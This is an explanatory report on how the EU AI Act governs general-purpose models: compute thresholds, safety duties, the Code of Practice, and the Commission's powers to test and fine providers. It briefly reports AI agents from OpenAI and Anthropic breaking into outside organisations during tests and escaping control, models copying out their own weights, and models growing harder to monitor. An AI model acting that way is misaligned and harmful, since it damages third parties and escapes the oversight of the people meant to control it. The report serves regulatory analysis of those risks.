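Under Article 52, the provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. It might show that the model performs much worse than the leading ones. It generally can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage a risk, not as proof that the risk is absent. The stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when it informs the provider.

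The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Commission assesses whether the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and can consider its autonomy and use of tools. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

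A provider whose model is below the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations has little to do until the Commission designates the model. The Commission says it doesn't expect such a provider to notify it before then. Article 51 could be read more strictly, because it covers any model with high-impact capabilities and uses training computation only to presume that a model has them.

The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, although it can protect trade secrets. There seems to be no official list yet. In late October 2026, the Commission's *Article 52* page set out the duty to publish one and linked to the guidelines, but not to a list. Unofficial lists are unreliable because outsiders often have to guess how much computation a company used and can't know which arguments the Commission has accepted.

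### Is computation a good proxy for risk?

The best argument for using computation is that a company can calculate it before the model exists. Tests of the model's abilities have to come later, and a low score can be misleading. A company also has less room to dispute the number of operations than to dispute whether its model is "advanced".

But training computation doesn't measure what a model can do. Better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one without counting the computation used to train the stronger model. The threshold also leaves out most of what happens after training. For example, a better scaffold or a larger token budget can make a model much more capable without adding to its training computation.

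A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard should rise as they improve. As training runs grow, a threshold of 10²⁵ will cover more models that are well behind the frontier. The Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the Act still has the original number after the July 2026 amendments.

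The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), coordinated a pool of experts who worked on ways to classify models. One of their six reports was about computation thresholds.

Computation works fairly well as a first filter because the law provides a way to correct mistakes in both directions. It is easier to correct the classification of a harmless model above the threshold, because its provider has good reason to object. The provider of a dangerous model below the threshold has no reason to come forward, so the Commission or the scientific panel has to notice it. Raising the threshold would spare some companies unnecessary work, but it would also make the EU depend more on its own ability to test models.

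### What Article 55 adds

Providers of systemic-risk models have four more duties under Article 55:

1. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses and documenting the results.
2. They must assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU, whether the risks come from developing, releasing or using the model.
3. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
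4. They must protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

The first two requirements make safety testing a legal obligation for these companies, but the article doesn't specify which dangers to test for, what score is too high, or whether anyone outside the company has to take part.

The Commission has been more specific about which events count as incidents. It counts serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company. It also counts events in which a model directly or indirectly causes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights law.

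It is less clear how far these duties apply to unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission treats internal use as a market release at least when it is essential to a product or service for others, or when it affects people's rights in the EU. A company that used a new model only to help build the next one could argue that neither condition applied.

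This matters because some of the worst known incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests, and companies increasingly use models internally before releasing them. The Commission could reply that Article 55 explicitly covers risks from development and that the duty to notify can begin before training. That reading is reasonable, but a company could use the definition to dispute it. A rule that clearly covered powerful models in internal use would be better.

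### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice fills in much of the detail that Article 55 leaves out. Published on 10 July 2025, it is a voluntary document that providers can use to show they meet the Act's requirements. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led work on the safety chapter for nine months, according to their statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks.

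The safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation, such as using the model to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

The first three closely match UK AISI's priorities. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their model might create.

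Each signatory writes a company-wide safety and security framework, which explains how the company will measure each risk, how much risk it will accept, and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. It then applies the framework to a particular model in a model report, which gives the test results, describes the safeguards and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company sends both documents to the AI Office, and the model report is normally due by the time the model is released.

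These documents could make evasion harder. If a company has written down its limit before testing, the AI Office can see whether the company later changed it to allow a launch. But the company still chooses the limit, so even a clear and well-argued framework can be lax.

### When signatories need outside evaluators

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model, in addition to their own tests. The safety chapter allows two exceptions.

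A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been fully assessed. Broadly, the new model must do no better on relevant benchmarks, create no new ways to cause serious harm, and have no other known feature that increases the risk. This exception is sensible for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but it depends partly on low benchmark scores, which are weak evidence that a model is safe.

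The other exception applies if the company looks early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of an adequate search. The company can then go ahead without an outside test, but it must treat that as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

This second exception could matter a lot, because few organisations can test a frontier model for weapons or control risks. It prevents a shortage of evaluators from keeping a safe model off the market, but it also makes the requirement weakest for the risks that are hardest to test. The best remedy is to increase the supply of evaluators, since a stricter rule would not do so. The provider also chooses its evaluators, so it could favour lenient ones.

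### How quickly signatories report incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for doing so. The deadlines start when the provider learns, or has good reason to think, that its model was involved.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
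| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company gets less time to report stolen model weights than a death, probably because stolen weights can spread within hours and a quick warning can still limit the damage. If the incident continues, the company must send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

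The deadlines can't help if the company doesn't notice the incident. A developer with weak monitoring could take even longer to notice one than UK AISI did in July and still meet its deadline.

### What signing means in law

A company that follows the Code can use this as evidence that it complies with the Act, but the Commission may disagree. Once a European harmonised standard exists, it will offer more protection, because a company that follows it will be presumed to meet the duties it covers.

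The July 2026 amendments slightly reduced the Code's potential legal weight. The Commission could previously approve a code formally and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Omnibus removed that power, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and don't need formal approval. Under the amended Article 56, the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can still impose common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

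In practice this changes little, because the Commission and the Board had already confirmed that the 2025 Code was adequate. The Commission says it will consider updating the Code at least every two years, or sooner if there is an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm. AI can change a lot in two years, so the faster procedure may matter more.

### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it makes the same safety commitments as OpenAI or Google but has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

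When the Commission published the first signatories, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta had refused to sign the code. In September 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were still not on the list. Any of them can still sign, since there is no deadline.

Refusing to sign doesn't exempt a company from the Act. Meta has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as if it had signed, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own way of meeting them is adequate. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

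The larger difference is probably that the Act, unlike the Code, doesn't explicitly require outside evaluators or set a five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that thorough internal testing is enough, or that reporting a theft after eight days was not an undue delay. The Commission could disagree, but it would have to rely on the Act's general wording, whereas it could hold a signatory to the commitments that company had made.

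US officials accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code of practice. This is an exaggeration, since Meta did not sign and the Commission still has to consider other ways of complying. But the Commission deliberately made signing the easier option.

### When the duties apply

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models released from that date. For the first year, the Commission promised to treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith, and to help them comply. This leniency was one of the clearest advantages of signing, and it ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission became able to enforce the duties with fines. Signatories still have a more predictable way to show that they comply.

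Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later deadline may also cover much newer products, because the Commission treats every version that the same provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model, even if the provider sells the later version under a new name.

Suppose a company finished a large training run in early 2025 and released the model that June. In autumn 2026, it trains the model further, making it far better at hacking, and sells it as a new product. Under the Commission's approach, the new product could still count as the June 2025 model, which would give the company until August 2027 to comply. The Commission acknowledges that the transitional period can cover current releases.

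The Commission chose this definition because it is hard to say how much change makes a model new, and companies need a clear rule. Those are fair reasons not to restart the paperwork after every small update, but they are weak grounds for delaying safety duties when further training has made a model much more dangerous. Outsiders often can't tell which releases benefit from the definition, because companies rarely publish which training run a product came from.

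## The Commission's power to evaluate a model

A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU runs its own tests and writes its own reports. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to check both by demanding documents and, if those aren't enough, by testing the model. Article 88 of the AI Act makes the Commission solely responsible for enforcing the duties of model providers, which it does through the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act.

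### From a complaint to a fine

Article 89 lets downstream providers, which are businesses that build products on someone else's model, complain to the AI Office. For example, a software company in Lisbon could complain if the office assistant it built on an American model sometimes tried to break into other companies' systems. The company would have to describe the facts and name the rules it thinks the model's provider has broken. A complaint doesn't establish that anyone broke the law, according to a law firm's guide on Mondaq, but a well-supported one can give the AI Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry.

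The AI Office can also find the problem through its own monitoring. When enforcement began, it opened a reporting channel for downstream providers and a secure one for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Members of the public also got a complaint tool, but only for finished AI systems, not the models they are built on.

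Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert.

The next step is usually a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documents a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. Before a request is sent, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which gives the company a chance to explain itself.

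If the Lisbon company's problem is still unexplained, the AI Office can test the model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* gives the two grounds on which the law allows this:

1. The AI Office needs to assess whether the provider is meeting its obligations, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
2. The AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks in the EU from a model in the systemic-risk class, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel.

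On the first ground, the AI Office can test a model only if the documents weren't enough, and it must be able to explain why they weren't. On the second, it can test the model without first relying on documents.

Either way, the Commission has to consult the AI Board beforehand. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March. Article 92 doesn't require a meeting, so the Commission could presumably consult the member states in writing. If it waited for a meeting, it could lose more than three months, and a developer could replace the model in that time.

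If the AI Office finds a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concern about that risk. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under EU product safety law, such as a hearing before a decision.

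Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that deliberately or negligently breaks the rules, ignores or misleadingly answers a request for information, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a measure under Article 93.

### What the Commission can demand to see

Article 92 mentions access through an API (an interface that lets software use the model) and access to source code, but leaves the details to a later law. The Commission adopted that law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, on 20 July 2026, and it took effect on 10 August. It requires every access decision to specify the technical means, tools and components the provider must supply, the conditions of access and the deadline.

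The decision can also set minimum standards for the connection's speed and capacity. These standards matter because some cyber tests run for more than a day, and a provider that grants access could still make them impossible by giving the testers a slow connection.

Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission can ask for:

- access through an API or from inside the company
- the source code and the weights
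- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running

The list isn't exhaustive. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and for more if the evaluation requires it. The provider must also remove any restriction that would seriously hinder the evaluation. Such restrictions probably include the model's safeguards when testers want to measure what it can do without them, although the regulation doesn't mention safeguards specifically.

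On paper, this is much more than the voluntary institutes can count on. But each demand must suit the evaluation's objectives. The AI Office would find it hard to justify requesting the weights if it only wanted to know whether a chatbot gives bomb-making instructions to ordinary users.

The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of what the testers do, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. This keeps the test questions from the developer without the Commission needing its own copy of the weights.

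The Commission can't easily confirm that all logging is off unless it also uses its right to inspect the hosting computers. Logs also help people notice when an agent does something dangerous, and in July UK AISI took up to three days to notice. If the Commission switches off a provider's logs during a cyber test, it needs good monitoring of its own.

### Choosing independent experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It has three ways to do this:

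1. It can publish a call for applicants and, if it likes, use the responses to create a standing list. It can then pick people from the list without another selection procedure.
2. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.
3. It can hire evaluators through the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

The first two work better in an emergency, if the list already exists. Procurement is slower but makes sense for a large contract, such as building a new cyber range.

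To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider, including the one under investigation, over at least the previous 12 months. Experts have to declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

The 12-month check could leave the Commission short of evaluators, because most people who know how to test frontier models learned it by working with developers. The Code of Practice may make the shortage worse. Signatories have to hire outside evaluators, and every evaluator that accepts such a contract looks less independent to the Commission for at least a year. However, the regulation tells the Commission to take contracts into account, not to reject everyone who has one. The Commission could reasonably let an evaluator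 that did a small job for Google test a model from Meta, and turn down one that gets most of its income from developers.

The Commission must also consider whether an expert has evaluated models for it before. It gives no reason, but it may want to avoid experts who depend on its fees. The rule could also count against the people with the most relevant experience.

Providers can object to an expert but can't veto one. The Commission can end the expert's appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify. This standard is high, probably to stop providers from using objections to delay a test. The Commission can also dismiss an expert who loses their independence or fails to protect confidential information.

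### Interim measures and the right to reply

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. This is the closest thing in the EU's rules to a power to stop a release. The Commission can order these measures only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

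The second condition means that danger alone isn't enough. In practice, this may not matter much for the most capable models, because their providers must reduce systemic risks, and releasing a dangerous model would itself suggest that they had failed to do so.

A provider could also challenge in court the Commission's power to impose interim measures. The Commission based its regulation on two passages of the Act that require it to set out the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines. Neither mentions interim measures. A company might argue that only the Act itself could give the Commission a power to block a product before any finding of guilt. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and that urgent cases need a faster version of that power.

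Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can ask for more time if it gives good reasons. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. Three weeks is a short time to dispute how a model behaved over thousands of test runs, but by then the company will usually have been answering questions for months.

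The provider also gets the documents that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted documents on the file, except for officials' internal papers, but they can't share them with the provider. This helps protect a downstream company or a rival that supplied evidence.

The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts this period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if, for example, the provider supplied misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

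### How large a fine can be

The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains. If T is the turnover, then:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

The two amounts are equal when T is €15 million ÷ 0.03, or €500 million. Above that, the percentage sets the limit.

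| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| €30 billion | €900 million | €900 million | 3% |

Some news reports mention fines of up to 7% of turnover. Those apply to other offences, such as banned uses of AI.

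The calculation uses turnover from the previous financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's turnover rose from €10 billion to €40 billion in a year, the maximum fine would be €300 million, or 0.75% of its current turnover. Many fines would be below the maximum because the Commission must also consider how serious the offence was and how long it lasted.

Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales. A developer that fears losing its lead might find a fine of that size cheaper than delaying a launch by several months. Losing the European market would cost it far more, so the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is probably the better deterrent.

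### The first requests for information

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026, but sources differ on the exact date. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while the guide on Mondaq gives 29 August.

The earlier date is almost certainly right. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which was online by 26 August, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the Commission had used its powers for the first time "this week". The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the enforcement. The 29th was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that she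 posted that weekend.

The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen later said, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*, that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. According to Mondaq, the copyright questions went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

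The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. The guidance could improve company testing even if no case follows, since the Act gives few details.

Sources also disagree about whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". In some areas of EU law, a company can decline to answer a simple request but not one made by formal Commission decision. Mondaq describes this distinction for AI systems but calls the requests to model providers legally binding. Mondaq is probably right, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. "Simple" therefore seems to describe only the form of the request.

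### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The most important case so far followed incidents in summer 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. Citing a Euronews report that her outlet had not verified, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

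In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk, citing the news site Rapporteur, reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, though Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this an investigation, which is fair in the ordinary sense of the word. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and reports that it was assessing the replies. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies before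 the end of the year, but that the decision could slip to January.

By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had begun an Article 92 evaluation of any model. Formal proceedings wouldn't have to include one, since the Commission can impose a fine based on documents alone.

For these incidents, documents may be more useful anyway. Logs and internal messages can establish what an agent did in July and what its developer knew at the time, which testing the model in December can't. An evaluation would be more useful for the question about monitoring, because testers with full access could compare what a model does with what its developer's monitoring detects.

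Campaigners want the Commission to go further. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI argued in July that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). That period ends at the beginning of February 2027. Three other groups sent EU leaders an open letter, summarised by Uuk, asking them to support every step from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Their best argument is that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Requests for information produce more of these declarations, so the Commission eventually has to test one.

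### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply to the summer incidents, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes research and development before a market release. Constantin reports that some lawyers think this means the Commission has no authority over testing.

A Commission official accepted part of this argument in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official believed this had happened with Hugging Face.

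This interpretation makes sense as policy, but the text of the Act gives it little support. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others for business purposes. An agent that breaks into a server may do a lot of damage, but it has not been placed on the market, because nobody has supplied it to anyone.

The Commission has better arguments. The exclusion applies only before a model reaches the market, so it doesn't protect a company that was testing a model it already sold in the EU. The Commission also treats all versions from the same large training run as one model, so a new version in testing could count as part of a model already on the market. The courts don't have to accept that approach. Bloomberg's sources suggest another approach, treating the incidents as evidence that the companies' risk assessments had failed.

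Timing is a separate problem, because the attack on Hugging Face happened in mid-July, about two weeks before the Commission could fine anyone. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called this "an uncomfortable coincidence", according to Soares. Under EU law, authorities generally can't impose a penalty that didn't apply at the time of the conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it focused on failures that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that a company left in place, or on misleading answers to its requests.

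### Releases without approval

A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the AI Office may have no time to run its own tests before the release. It gets early notice of very large models, but a signatory's model report may arrive only on the day of the release.

The Commission also probably cannot compel access any earlier, because Article 92 has the same gap for models still in development. The EU's compulsory power is therefore weakest before a launch, when the safety institutes, which rely on voluntary access, do some of their most useful work. The AI Office could still ask for such access, although developers are warier of a regulator.

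### Companies and models outside the EU

The Act doesn't apply to a model that its developer keeps off the EU market. If Anthropic's September restrictions kept Mythos 5.1 out of the EU entirely, the Commission had no power to demand a test, even though someone could have used the model to attack a European hospital. Stricter enforcement could encourage developers to keep their most dangerous models out of Europe, and the AI Office would then know less about them.

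A foreign company that offers its models in the EU must obey the Act. The Commission can fine it, but may struggle to collect the money if the company has no property or paying customers in Europe. The Commission can still restrict the model, which works well for a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers but badly for an open model that people have already downloaded. The Chinese companies that received requests in August may be the first test of what the Commission can do about a provider that doesn't answer.

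### Pressure from Washington

Soares reports that after the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expects formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension.

The Google fine shows that the Commission is willing to punish a large American company despite such threats. However, the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model, request a measure or impose a fine without requiring it to do any of these. If political pressure led it to ask another round of questions instead of opening a case, outsiders would find that hard to distinguish from ordinary caution.

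The Democrats' victory in November's congressional elections may help a little. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules for AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. But Trump remains in office, and another export order like the one in June could force a developer to choose between disobeying the US government and paying a European fine.

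### Review by the courts

A provider can challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU's courts. If the decision is a fine, judges can review the amount as well as the law, and they can cancel, reduce or increase it. This review protects companies from a regulator that both investigates and decides cases.

A company that challenges an access decision in court must still open its model to the testers unless a judge suspends the decision. This matters because court cases can take years, and a frontier model may be out of date within months. The company might persuade a judge by arguing that handing over the weights would cause irreversible harm. The Commission could weaken that argument by testing the model on the company's own computers, which its regulation allows. The limitation period also stops running while a case is in court, so a company can't escape a fine by dragging out the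 lawsuit.

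## How the EU is building the capacity to evaluate

The Commission can order a company to give testers access to its model, but it still needs people who can do the testing. It can use the AI Office's own staff, members of the scientific panel, outside contractors or experts from national governments.

### The AI Office and its safety unit

The AI Office is a directorate of the Commission's digital policy department. At the end of July 2026, a Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff in six teams. The teams that matter most for general-purpose models are AI safety, which had 38 people, and regulation and compliance, which had 34. According to the European Commission's hiring notice *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), technical, legal and policy specialists investigate suspected breaches together.

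The office also promotes AI, including through the Apply AI Strategy, which the European Commission launched in October 2025 to get more businesses, especially small ones, to use the technology. Britain separated testing from promotion in 2023, but the EU has both in one directorate. Officials who want European companies to adopt AI might hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of those companies already use. It helps that separate teams handle testing and promotion, although they share senior managers.

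### Making sense of the staff numbers

When enforcement began, press reports differed on the size of the office's staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the New York Times counted about 40 in the safety unit in late September. Both figures probably refer to the team of 38, counted at a different time or in a slightly different way.

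Confusingly, the Commission also wants to add 38 posts to the office. It had only proposed these posts, which depend on the EU's budget for 2027, when AP reported on 31 July that the EU was already expanding the office by 38 people.

The highest number is an estimate of how many people the office needs. Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site, cites Touzet of SaferAI as saying that about 35 people supervise the most powerful models, then adds that the job will probably take more than 150. The second figure seems to be hers too, but the wording is ambiguous, and the article gets her first name wrong. Eight think tanks asked for a similar number, 160 by 2030, in an open letter described in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item from AI Founders.

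| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 145 | Everyone in the AI Office, July 2026 |
| 36 to 40 | The AI safety team, July to September 2026 |
| 34 | The regulation and compliance team, July 2026 |
| About 35 | Touzet's estimate of the staff who work on enforcement |
| 38 | Extra posts proposed for 2027 |
| Over 150 | Estimate of the enforcement staff needed |

The office has 145 staff in total, but most of them don't do the work for which critics want 150 people. If all 38 new recruits joined the safety team, it would have 76 people, about half of 150. With the compliance team, the total would be 110. Even 110 is a generous count, because some of the compliance team presumably works on AI systems built into very large online platforms, which the AI Office also supervises, according to The Brussels Times.

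Neither Dagens PS nor AI Founders breaks the estimate down by task, as IFP did for the American centre, but the estimate is plausible. UK AISI has about 200 people and no enforcement duties, while the AI Office has to test models, read companies' safety reports and prepare cases that will withstand a court challenge. However, the Act makes companies do most of the testing, so the office may need fewer people to build tests than UK AISI does.

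The current safety team of 38 is small even for checking companies' work. In August, the Commission sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, so the team has fewer than four people for each company. Building tests would add to that work, and UK AISI needed five months to build its hardest cyber range.

### Why hiring is slow

The July 2026 hiring notice advertises about 40 contract jobs over the course of 2027, presumably the same 38 posts. The Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment if the budget falls short. Some of the jobs are for lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals rather than testers.

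The Commission is looking for technical staff who can red-team models, protect model weights, study weapons and manipulation risks, or understand the chips that AI runs on. A few dozen recruits can't cover all these subjects in any depth, which is one reason the office also pays for outside expertise.

Applicants must be citizens of an EU country, have thorough knowledge of one EU language and satisfactory knowledge of another, and pass the EU's multiple-choice test for contract staff. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it up to six years in total. This is better than Britain's two-year limit on appointments made without competition, because a tester could stay long enough to finish a case. But the office will eventually lose people it has trained, unless they find another kind of post.

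The hiring procedure is slow by industry standards. Applications closed on 8 September 2026 for jobs that start in 2027, so even the first recruits would wait almost four months after the deadline, and others could wait more than a year. AI specialists in Britain expected to start work about a week after applying.

Dagens PS blames slow recruitment largely on the EU's rigid pay levels, which can't compete with private AI salaries. UK AISI also pays less than the private sector, but it could offer its chief research officer at least £230,000. The Commission pays contract staff according to fixed grades, so it has little room to offer more to a researcher who already has an offer from a developer.

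The nationality rule is also stricter than Britain's. DSIT told applicants for chief research officer that it might be able to make exceptions, but the Commission's notice mentions none. Going by the nationalities the Commission lists for its scientific panel, 13 of the 60 members could not apply for a job in the office they advise. Citizenship is a rough guide to whether someone can keep a secret, so vetting could deal more directly with the security risk usually cited to justify such a rule.

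### The Lead Scientific Adviser

The AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer science professor at Oxford. The Commission announced his appointment at the end of July. Its press release describes his field as the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems, which Commission officials see as central to the office's work.

Verification means proving mathematically that a system stays within set limits. Researchers can't yet do this for a frontier language model as a whole, so Abate's methods won't replace the tests that UK AISI runs. His background should still help him judge what a test result supports, because companies often have to base general safety claims in their model reports on a limited number of tests.

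One adviser can't make up for a shortage of testers, but he can help the office decide which tests to run and whether a contractor's work is good enough. He can probably also help with recruitment, since researchers like to work for someone who understands what they do.

### The scientific panel

The scientific panel gives the office access to many more specialists than it could hire. The Commission invited applications in mid-2025 and appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began. Members serve renewable two-year terms. Their expertise includes testing models, cyber-attacks, protecting companies' systems and measuring training computation.

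Under the European Commission's (2025) call, at least four fifths of the members should come from the EU or associated European countries. Each EU country has at least one member, and no country has more than three. Ten members on the Commission's published list come from elsewhere, two fewer than the maximum. They include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Miles Brundage, whose proposals for private auditing are among the most detailed available.

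The quotas probably leave the panel with less expertise, because specialists in frontier models are not spread evenly across Europe. But they also give small countries a reason to trust the panel's advice, which matters because the Commission must consult member states before it tests a model.

The panel's members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The Commission formally makes both appointments on the panel's recommendation.

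The panel can, on its own initiative, send the AI Office a qualified alert about a systemic risk or ask the Commission to demand documents or information from a provider. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the request for information needs the support of at least a third of the members, or 20 if all the seats are filled. The members must show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and the AI Office can refuse it. The panel can't order a test or question a company on its own authority.

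This arrangement keeps advisers from using the Commission's powers without its agreement. But it makes the panel a weak check if the AI Office is reluctant to act. The panel can still put a concern in writing, which would be awkward for the Commission if the danger later proved real.

The panel had met for the first time by the end of July. On 9 October it held a special meeting about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring new models and recursive self-improvement. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models escaping control and the difficulty of monitoring new ones. The panel's advice may have prompted the questions, although the summer's incidents were reason enough to ask them. Uuk reports that the chair and vice-chair also met the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, which represents industry, academics and civil society, to discuss how the bodies could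 work together.

There seems to be no public record of a qualified alert so far. An alert would have added little after the summer's incidents, because the companies had already reported them to the Commission. It would be more useful for a danger that only specialists had noticed, such as a model below the computation threshold that performed unusually well in biology.

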